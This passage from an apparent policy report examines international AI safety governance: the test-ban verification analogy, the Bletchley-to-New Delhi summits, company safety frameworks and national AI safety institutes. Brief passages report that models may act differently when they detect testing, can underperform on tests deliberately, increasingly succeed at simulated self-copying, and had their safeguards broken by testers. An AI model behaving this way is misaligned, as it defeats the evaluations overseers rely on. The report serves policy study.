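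But the treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. According to Corden, the senators' concerns included whether compliance could be verified and whether the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing. Twenty years of technical work on verification had not convinced everyone that cheating would be caught, and it could not resolve the concern about reliability. Until the treaty enters into force, no member can demand an inspection at the site of a suspicious event.

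Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty and fewer than a dozen after it. The seismologists probably deserve little credit for that drop, because the superpowers had stopped testing for their own reasons before the negotiations began. But the group had already worked out how to verify a test ban, so once the superpowers were willing to sign one, nobody had to spend another ten years on that problem.

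### How far AI testing resembles seismology

Much of the group's way of working would suit AI. Its second test is the best argument for starting early, because four competent teams analysed the same earthquakes, produced different lists, and discovered this when no decision depended on the results. Two laboratories testing whether the same AI model can help with biological weapons could disagree as much if they use different questions, give the model different tools or score the answers differently. Government institutes have already begun joint tests of AI models, which can expose such differences. A standing group with American and Chinese members could go further by giving experts from both sides years to learn how far to trust each other's methods.

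A technical expert group on AI verification would also be ready if politics shifted. A serious accident might make Washington and Beijing want an agreement within months, and they would be more likely to get a good one if someone had already tested ways of checking compliance. In the meantime, governments that are wary of committing themselves can take part. Brazil and Norway are now making that argument for a similar group on nuclear disarmament. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* reports that they stress the work is neither a substitute for disarmament nor a precondition for it.

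The comparison with frontier AI fails on what outsiders can observe. Norway's seismic array, NORSAR, recorded Soviet tests from Norwegian territory without needing anyone's permission. After the Cold War, researchers compared the seismic records with the superpowers' own lists of tests, and PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, writes that NORSAR "had them all". The outside world missed a Soviet blast of a third of a kiloton in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979, but it later turned up in NORSAR's automatic records, 2,200 kilometres away.

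A training run sends out no comparable signal. Satellites can spot a large data centre, and its electricity use gives some idea of how much computing it does. But the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a company can spread one training run over several sites. Anyone who wants to know how a company is using its chips needs records or equipment inside the building.

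Learning how a model tends to behave is harder still. Testers have to prompt the model itself, and they can try only a small fraction of the requests users will make. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The nearest equivalent in seismology is muffling an explosion by setting it off in a cavity, but that takes a deliberate and expensive effort by a government, whereas a model's behaviour might mislead testers without its developer knowing.

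Governments also have no shared definition of a dangerous AI model, whereas a nuclear explosion either happened or did not. The seismic monitoring design of 1978 was still sound in 1996 because rock does not change, but a test written for this year's AI models may be too easy for next year's.

A laboratory in Oslo is as independent of a model's developer as Norway's seismologists were of the Soviet Union, but only if the model is free to download.

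## The AI summits since Bletchley

In November 2023 Britain invited governments and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park, partly to get access to the leading models for testing before release. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Twenty-eight countries signed the first declaration and 87 signed the latest, but the latest contained almost nothing about frontier safety.

### Four declarations

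| Summit | Host | Countries that signed (besides the EU) | United States | China | What they agreed on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | 28 | Signed | Signed | Models could cause catastrophic harm, and developers should test them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | 10 leaders, 27 ministers | Signed both texts | Signed neither | Ministers would help define thresholds for severe risk |
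| Paris, February 2025 | France | About 60 | Refused | Signed | Very little |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 87 | Signed | Signed | Security matters, and measures are voluntary |

At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that the companies building them had a particularly strong responsibility to ensure their safety, including by testing them. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria among the signatories.

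A smaller group supported a more practical statement about governments and companies working together on testing. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who took part as president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described this in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023) as a commitment by 28 governments, including China. But the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names only ten countries, not including China, along with the EU and a group of companies. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to give Britain access to their models before release had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

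The governments at Seoul came closest to a specific rule. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their two examples of dangerous abilities were helping someone make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China was on neither list of signatories, though *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China did not rule out taking part later.

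France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to attract investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for French AI. A researcher who attended recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that companies presented their safety plans in hotels around the city because the summit had no place for them. The Times reported that the United States had insisted on a statement that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety".

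The United States still refused to sign, which many observers attributed to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. Britain also refused, saying the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. China signed. The statement did not include the risk thresholds that ministers had promised at Seoul.

India got both powers to sign in New Delhi. The declaration, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), mostly concerns access to AI, skills, energy and economic growth. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Its short passage on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures". Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* compares the Paris and New Delhi summits and concludes that Washington will accept voluntary coordination but no supranational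 constraint.

The 87 countries that signed the New Delhi declaration make up 45% of the UN's members. That is well above Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of one third, and both critical states are among them. But the signatures are not a norm cascade, because the declaration contains no frontier safety norm to spread. The negotiators of R2P also won over the great powers in 2005 by removing what those powers disliked, but the final text kept a duty that critics could later accuse a government of neglecting. The New Delhi declaration contains little that a government or developer could violate.

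Still, the summit had some value for future negotiations because it kept the United States and China in the same forum and brought in many countries that Britain had not invited to Bletchley. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people had hoped the summit would give middle powers a credible way to shape AI, and that some of them left with mixed feelings.

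### What companies promised at Seoul

The most useful result of the Seoul summit was a set of promises by companies. Sixteen signed at first, according to the UK government, and the total later reached twenty. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before release, and to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised to explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold, and to publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit. If they could not bring a model's risks below the threshold, they would not develop or release it.

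By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. All three Chinese signatories were among the eight that had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an assessment by independent experts, reports that more than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025. So the Paris deadline probably had some effect, even though the summit's hosts had moved on to other subjects.

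The frameworks are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and most left themselves discretion over important decisions, such as whether to pause development. Several judged their own risks relative to their competitors', so if one company lowered its standards, others could follow without breaking their promises.

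These scores use a demanding scale. Aircraft makers have had decades of accidents to learn from, whereas nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe. The study also graded documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. Even so, a company could score 54% by copying the best practice that any of the twelve had already adopted on each criterion, so most companies had room to improve without waiting for new science.

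Some companies have also weakened their promises. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's company, promised to let outside experts test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment and said only that it might show outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi summit ended, when it dropped its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety measures. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

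Anthropic's change is hard to reconcile with what it signed at Seoul. In its defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks the company is taking, although it no longer promises to stop.

The companies' explanations for these changes are mixed evidence that they recognise a norm. Anthropic explained publicly why it could not keep its promise, much as the United States explained why it could not give up its landmines in Korea. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for some of the other changes, which suggests that those companies expected little criticism.

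Earlier voluntary commitments, which sixteen developers made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, give a better idea of which companies comply. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave an average score of 74% to the six developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and 41% to the other ten. The association publishes guidance on how to comply, so membership may have helped. But its members are mostly large, closely watched companies that might have scored well anyway.

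Outsiders still have few ways to check whether developers keep their promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points to scarce public information and the absence of standard external audits. Outside the EU, California has gone furthest in turning the promises into an obligation. Its 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The law gives the frameworks some force, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague.

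### Why "safety" became unpopular

In June 2025, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". Two years earlier, the G7 had started work on a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) attributes the shift mainly to the change of government in Washington.

Part of the problem was politicization, in which supporting a norm comes to be seen as taking a political side. The term "AI safety" had sometimes covered bias and misinformation as well as weapons and loss of control. Senator Ted Cruz accused one AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with censorship under the Biden administration. A Republican who worried about biological weapons might therefore distrust a safety agreement that also covered bias or misinformation. The Trump administration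 also opposed foreign regulation of American technology companies and regarded AI as a race with China.

But Washington's actions do not explain why France changed its mind. In 2022 France proposed that the EU's AI law should cover general-purpose models. Eighteen months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French company Mistral raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been a minister under Macron. A middle power may well stop supporting strict rules for frontier developers once it thinks it might have one of its own.

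Supporters of frontier safety norms need answers to three complaints in particular.

Vance said in Paris that restrictions on AI would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Kraus argues more carefully that governments may write rules for a technology that soon changes. For example, a single test before release makes less sense if a model keeps learning afterwards. The usual reply is that a serious accident could damage public trust and hold the industry back for longer than testing would. Governments also need years to build institutions, so waiting until the danger is obvious may leave them too little time. These are good reasons to start work on testing early, but weaker reasons to fix the details of a test in law. A developer that waits for test results would also still be at a disadvantage if a rival released its model in the meantime.

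**Safety rules protect incumbents.** Large companies can afford lawyers and testers more easily than new ones can. O warned in 2023 that the cost of complying with the EU's law could "kill Mistral". Governments can avoid much of this problem by applying the rules only above a threshold of computing power that few companies reach. Much richer companies than Mistral also lobbied against regulation, which suggests they did not expect to benefit from it. The complaint is more serious for models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw models would favour companies that keep theirs closed. Delegates already disagreed about downloadable models at Bletchley, where Cuéllar heard a few defend complete openness despite the risk of misuse.

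Many developing countries see safety as a rich country's priority, and worry more about being left without AI than about what the next model might do. At Bletchley, some delegates wanted more attention to technology transfer, and others to bias and lost jobs. The complaint grew stronger in June 2026, when the United States suddenly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that this caused massive disruption for companies and governments abroad. A government that has just lost access to a model may suspect that the next safety proposal is another reason to withhold access.

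The best reply is that poorer countries use many of the same models and often have fewer experts to deal with failures. They would benefit from shared test results and from tests in their own languages, which the ministers at Seoul said were needed. But these benefits don't resolve the complaint about who sets the agenda. Supporters of safety norms would have to offer these countries a part in designing the tests, and probably some access to AI.

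### Geneva and Shanghai, summer 2026

The United Nations is the obvious forum for including every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration that same month, so it was willing to endorse voluntary principles but not to give the UN even an advisory role.

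The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July and brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, spoke for about forty governments that promote freedom online. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. These dangers are serious, but none is specific to frontier models.

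Trump administration officials and the heads of the American frontier companies did not attend the UN's AI conference in Geneva that week. China sent a large delegation of officials and executives, who told ministers from countries such as Pakistan and Zambia that free Chinese models could help their economies.

China then promoted its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang had proposed a global body for AI cooperation in July 2025, and a year later President Xi Jinping presented the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. It has 29 founding members, equivalent to 15% of the UN's membership. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says they include no major Western democracy and describes the organisation as an initiative on infrastructure and skills for developing countries. Kendra Schaefer, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, thinks the offer is more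 attractive than China's previous attempts at such bodies but wants to see a broader range of countries join before calling it a success (DigiChina's *Forum*).

For frontier safety, Xi's speech may matter more than the organisation. Rebecca Arcesati, another specialist in the forum, says it contains Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. Xi also called for an early-warning system. Xiaomeng Lu, a political risk analyst, suggests that Chinese leaders gave little attention to the safety of their country's models when the models lagged behind, and are giving it more now that the models are approaching the frontier. This shift is encouraging because it came from a crucial state without much outside pressure. But Arcesati warns that "control" can also mean political control or keeping out foreign technology, and China still asks little of the developers of general-purpose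 models.

The smaller countries that the United States and China are courting have not simply chosen one. A US State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese promises of partnership give way to dependency. Tanzania, whose national fibre network was built by Chinese companies, is developing an AI model that local start-ups can base on either Chinese or American technology. Cameroon is testing a model for its civil servants on an IBM machine. Governments in this position need to compare the two powers' products, so they have some reason to support safety tests that neither power controls.

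The United States and China also planned direct talks on frontier AI. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier AI to be near the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September.

The next summit in the Bletchley series will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out its plans. One of the two priorities is the reliable and responsible development and use of AI, as La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports. Frontier safety could fit under that priority if a government puts it on the agenda.

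### How far each norm has spread

None of the five candidate norms has reached a cascade among states, but they differ in how much support they have and how far companies follow them.

| Norm | In words | In conduct | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 28 countries in 2023, including the United States and China | Common among leading American developers, which mostly choose their own tests | Emergence, though already a habit at some companies |
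| Published risk thresholds | 20 companies; 27 countries promised to help define them | 12 companies published frameworks by late 2025, mostly vague | Emergence; spread quickly among companies, then weakened |
| Incident reporting | A brief mention by ten countries at Seoul | Some developers publish accounts when they choose | Early emergence |
| Independent checks | 27 countries at Seoul promised to promote outside evaluation | Companies decide how much access to give, and can withdraw it | Emergence |
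| Human ability to intervene | Concern about losing control at Bletchley and Seoul, and from Xi | Companies mostly describe research they still have to do | Emergence |

Testing has the widest support, but 28 countries is less than half of the 65 needed to reach the tipping point. Risk thresholds have had a more visible effect on what companies do, since most of the twelve frameworks would probably not exist without the Seoul summit. They also show how easily a company can retreat when no government has defined what it must do. American and Chinese leaders have at different times expressed the same fear of losing human control over AI, which could help later negotiators. But Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against losing control of a model were among the least developed parts of companies' frameworks.

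Governments have been more willing to keep parts of the safety agenda under another name. Britain now calls its testing body the AI Security Institute, and the New Delhi declaration mentions security where earlier texts mentioned safety. Canada and Sweden similarly continued some of their work on atrocities without mentioning R2P. Using another name may be the easiest way to work with the current American government, which has less reason to object to protection against hackers and biological weapons. But "security" suggests defending a model against people who would misuse it, and may leave out harm that a model causes without anybody intending it.

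## AI safety institutes and their network

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, state-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), ten other countries have since followed Britain's example, often with its help.

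Institute staff know more about frontier models than almost anyone else in government, but they have little authority over the companies that build them. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a comparison of the earliest institutes by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, which found that the institutes do research, contribute to standards and help governments, companies and academics cooperate. An institute that wants to change what developers do therefore has to make its tests something developers expect to take.

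### How a test can become a norm

The process starts with a test that other people find convincing. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute produced a result that a minister with no scientific training can understand. It wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions and gave them to AI models and to experts, most of them with doctorates. The experts scored 38%. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that models first beat the experts in early 2024 and later exceeded their score by up to 60%.

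Britain's institute offers free use of Inspect, the software on which it runs many of its tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the United States. Shared software makes results easier to compare and lets developers run similar tests before the institute does. Once enough developers do this routinely, one that refuses will have to explain why, which is a sign that a norm exists.

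A standards body can then turn the method into a technical standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that such standards are mostly voluntary, but become binding if lawmakers refer to them in regulation. Less formal guidance has already spread from one country to another. Japan modelled its guidelines on a framework for managing AI risks published by NIST, the US standards agency.

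Standards bodies, however, typically revise a standard every five years, while AI tests go out of date much faster. Secrecy is a more awkward problem. Britain's institute does not publish the details of its most sensitive tests, because they could help someone misuse a model. The tests that matter most for public safety are therefore the hardest for other countries to repeat. Close allies can share the details privately, but countries such as Brazil or China would have to take the results on trust.

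The 2024 paper suggests dividing the work among groups of countries. Governments that signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul could agree on safety thresholds, the United States and China could agree on plans for responding to incidents, and the large international standards committees could handle subjects that benefit from wide participation. This would be quicker than asking everyone to agree on everything. But China is not in the group that would set the thresholds, which are of little use unless Chinese developers accept them too.

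### Six institutes compared

The institutes differ greatly in size. The figures below are only roughly comparable because they come from different years and measure slightly different things.

| Country | Started | Resources | Main work | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Testing models before and after release, research on safeguards | Part of a ministry, no statutory powers |
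| United States | November 2023 | $10 million from Congress for its first year | Standards, voluntary testing agreements with developers | Part of NIST, no regulatory powers |
| Japan | February 2024 | About 30 staff in late 2025 | Guides to testing for companies | Part of a government agency, not a regulator |
| Singapore | May 2024 | S$50 million for the university centre that hosts it | Testing methods, especially across languages | Not a regulator |
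| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Funding and coordinating research | Not a regulator |
| South Korea | November 2024 | About 30 staff planned at launch | Testing and policy research | Recognised in the AI Basic Act, but a ministry enforces the law |

Canada spends less than a tenth of what Britain does each year on its AI safety institute, and built it by coordinating existing organisations, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Smaller institutes can still be useful if they specialise. Singapore, for example, has led most of the joint work on how models behave in different languages, which is a good example of niche diplomacy.

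None of the six can order a developer to hand over an unreleased model. The American institute is better placed than the others because its government has jurisdiction over the leading developers. But in 2026 the White House made many of the important decisions itself. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the administration dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so other countries cannot adopt it.

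### What Britain's institute has found

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than thirty frontier models. DSIT, the government's science and technology department, reports that the institute has access agreements with the major developers. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers and more than £15 million to fund outside researchers.

Its clearest finding is that models improved quickly. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a human expert an hour, and by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. On simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, success rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute found no evidence at that point that models tried this without being prompted. Models could also deliberately do badly on a test when told to, so every other result should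 be treated with caution.

These numbers were soon out of date. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models it tested soon afterwards were well ahead of even that trend, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

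The institute's biology experiment may be the most useful one for supporting a safety norm. It asked people without relevant expertise to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as those who used only the internet. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so the experiment does not show that an amateur could make a weapon. But it provides some evidence for part of the causal link between models and harm to people, which is the weakest part of the case for frontier AI norms.

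The institute has also broken through the safeguards of every system it has tested, though some are much stronger than others. For certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed forty times as much effort to defeat one model as another released six months earlier. The institute's testing may have contributed to this difference, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. But the developers were also working on the problem, and nobody has separated the two effects.

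The AI Security Institute mainly shared its results with government and AI companies for its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. This probably made companies more willing to cooperate, but it also meant that outsiders could not use the results to praise careful developers or criticise careless ones.

The cost of good testing is another obstacle for countries that want to copy Britain's institute. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's capabilities, because a model that fails a task may succeed when given more computing power (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). An institute with a small budget could therefore mistakenly report that a dangerous model is safe.

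### Seventeen days without new models

Britain has known since 2024 that its access is insecure. That year a committee of MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused the early access agreed at Bletchley (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). The new government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*), but had not done so when another committee examined the subject in November 2026. In April of that year, the AI minister still described the institute's job as building evidence, and said that Britain should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

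The threat to British access to advanced models came from Washington as well as from companies. In July 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, said at a hearing that the United States had delayed that access in recent weeks (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)). In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the request as the institute's second setback that month.

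A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable if a model can find unknown flaws in software. The official also told Politico that the White House had made the request "because they're American companies", a reason that would apply equally to every future model.

The administration withdrew the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, described the withdrawal as a sign of a softer American position on international safety work. Two days earlier, President Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The reversal is encouraging, but Britain regained its access only because the administration changed its mind. If a close ally with the best-funded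 institute in the world can lose access this easily, Kenya or Canada could hardly expect better treatment.

### Three joint tests

The institutes formed an international network in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. By mid-2025 they had run three joint tests.

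| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1, free to download | Two models, both free to download | A mixture of downloadable and closed models |
| Subject | General knowledge, invented answers, several languages | Harmful requests in ten languages | AI agents that might leak information, commit fraud or hack |
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore and Britain |
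| Main lesson | Small differences in method can change the result | Safeguards vary by language, and AI graders can disagree with people | Testers need to agree on how to run and grade agents |

The February test was the most ambitious attempt to include countries that usually only use the models. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model then judged whether the answers were safe.

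The human and AI judges sometimes disagreed, and the AI judge's reliability varied. People cannot read every answer in a large test, so most testers use a model to grade at least some of them. If the AI judge misunderstands Telugu, a safe model may fail or an unsafe one may pass. The participants recommended clearer instructions for human reviewers, more checks on the AI judge, and translations that fit the local culture, since a literal translation of an English threat may not sound like a threat.

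In the July test, the participants chose to focus on their testing methods more than on the models' scores. An agent takes many steps to complete a task, so testers have to decide which tools it gets, how many attempts it can make, and whether to grade the final result or every step. An agent that tries to steal a password but fails because it misread a web page would pass a safety test that grades only the final result.

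These three trials exposed disagreements over method, as the second test by the Group of Scientific Experts had, but none produced a common procedure that members must follow. Members also relied heavily on models that anyone can download, so the tests provide little evidence of whether developers would let the whole network examine a model before release.

The United States helped lead the first test but does not appear among the participants in the other two. Nine other members, including Kenya and the European Union, continued the testing. Smaller states can therefore continue the technical work without the United States, at least when testing models that are already public.

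### Dropping the word "safety"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told MPs that the name better reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's work changed less than the new name implies. It had already concentrated on weapons and hacking. Its research in 2026 still covers whether models obey their developers, how people might lose control of them, and how they influence their users, and it has measured how many people in Britain use AI for emotional support. The government was mainly signalling that the institute would leave subjects such as bias and free speech alone.

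The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its work on cyber and biological risks. It also got new tasks, including assessing foreign AI systems and protecting American companies from what the department considered burdensome rules abroad. That last task may make it harder for other countries to treat the centre as a neutral judge of evidence.

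The network also changed its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name accurately describes the network's joint tests, but measuring AI systems is a less ambitious goal than making them safe. Members can agree that a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks without agreeing that anyone should withhold it from release.

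### China's counterpart

China is not a member of the network. In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it as China's version of a safety institute. Singer and colleagues studied it through interviews and Chinese-language documents. They found that its main purpose was to represent China in discussions abroad, and that it did not seem designed to test frontier models itself.

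The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Some test models, including for whether they help with dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues could not always judge the quality of the work. The association's formal relationship with the government is unclear, but its members can put ideas in front of senior officials because they include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council.

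Britain's institute has far more testers, but the Chinese group may have better access to the people who could regulate Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues thought a 2025 speech by Xi Jinping might already show the group's influence. They also warned that the Chinese government probably backed the group mainly to have a voice abroad, and that economic growth remained the government's priority. In July 2026, Xi referred to loss of control, which is consistent with the group having influence but does not show where the idea came from.

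China's contact with the other institutes has mostly taken place at conferences. Chinese experts attended a meeting in Singapore in April 2025 with people from the American, British, Canadian, French, Japanese and South Korean institutes. A joint test would better show whether the two sides can work together. The network could start by testing downloadable Chinese models, which many of its members' citizens already use, on subjects that reveal no secrets, such as fraud.

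### What the experts agreed on

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a shared account of the evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chaired it, and Britain's institute provided the staff. About a hundred experts contributed to each of the first two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. About thirty governments, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD nominated people to a panel that advised on the report. China took part in both editions. The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one.

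The report reflects expert agreement on which risks deserve attention and how good the evidence is for each. For example, the experts agreed that models were becoming better at tasks relevant to hacking and biological weapons. They did not agree on how likely people are to lose control of AI, or how soon. The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps to explain why so many governments could support the project. A diplomat can cite it to show that a danger is real, but it sets no thresholds for developers.

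The meeting in Singapore produced a companion document, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. More than a hundred people from eleven countries contributed, including academics from Tsinghua and MIT and staff from the leading American developers. The document divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Its most useful idea for diplomats is that competitors can share some safety research without giving up an advantage, much as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents.

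The participants agreed on research priorities but made no promises about conduct. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told a panel in New Delhi that AI still needed to move from science to usable rules. She compared this to aviation, where it takes a lot of research and testing to decide how far other aircraft should stay behind an Airbus A380, whose wake can be dangerous. She also said that Singapore planned a second edition of the consensus because the field had moved so quickly.

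### Making the institutes less dependent

The institutes have earned their technical reputation. Testers in other countries use British software, and companies have let the British institute see models they show to few other outsiders. But a reputation for good testing helps only if an institute can keep testing the newest models and somebody acts on the results. Four proposals would address at least part of this problem.

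**A legal right to test.** The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of any power to restrict or stop a release. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the AI Security Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. ControlAI, a campaign group, would go further and make the institute an independent regulator.

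A right of access would work well against a company that was merely reluctant, since Britain is a valuable market. It would have helped much less in September 2026, because a company facing a British legal order and a conflicting White House request could choose not to release its model in Britain, which would hurt British users. Regulation might also make developers more guarded with the institute's researchers. However, Iyer reports fears that institutes may become too close to the companies they depend on, and a legal right would let them be more critical. One solution would be to keep the institute as a technical adviser and give a separate regulator the power to demand access or stop a release.

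Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain's institute to help build a market of private testing firms, with its software as the common standard and a national body to certify them. They also suggest research on how to verify what AI developers are doing. This work needs no special access to models, so neither the White House nor a developer could easily interrupt it, and it could spread testing habits well beyond a few large companies. But it would need many of the institute's existing technical staff, whom Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching. An institute that rarely saw unreleased models would also soon lose some of its expertise.

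**More political support.** The institute's place inside government gives it direct access to ministers, which its directors used when they wrote publicly to the prime minister in November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). But it also leaves the institute exposed if a later government loses interest. Support from Parliament would offer some protection, but the institute has been careless about securing it. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that while his committee was writing the report that recommended stronger powers over AI developers, it waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting, and that the institute then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

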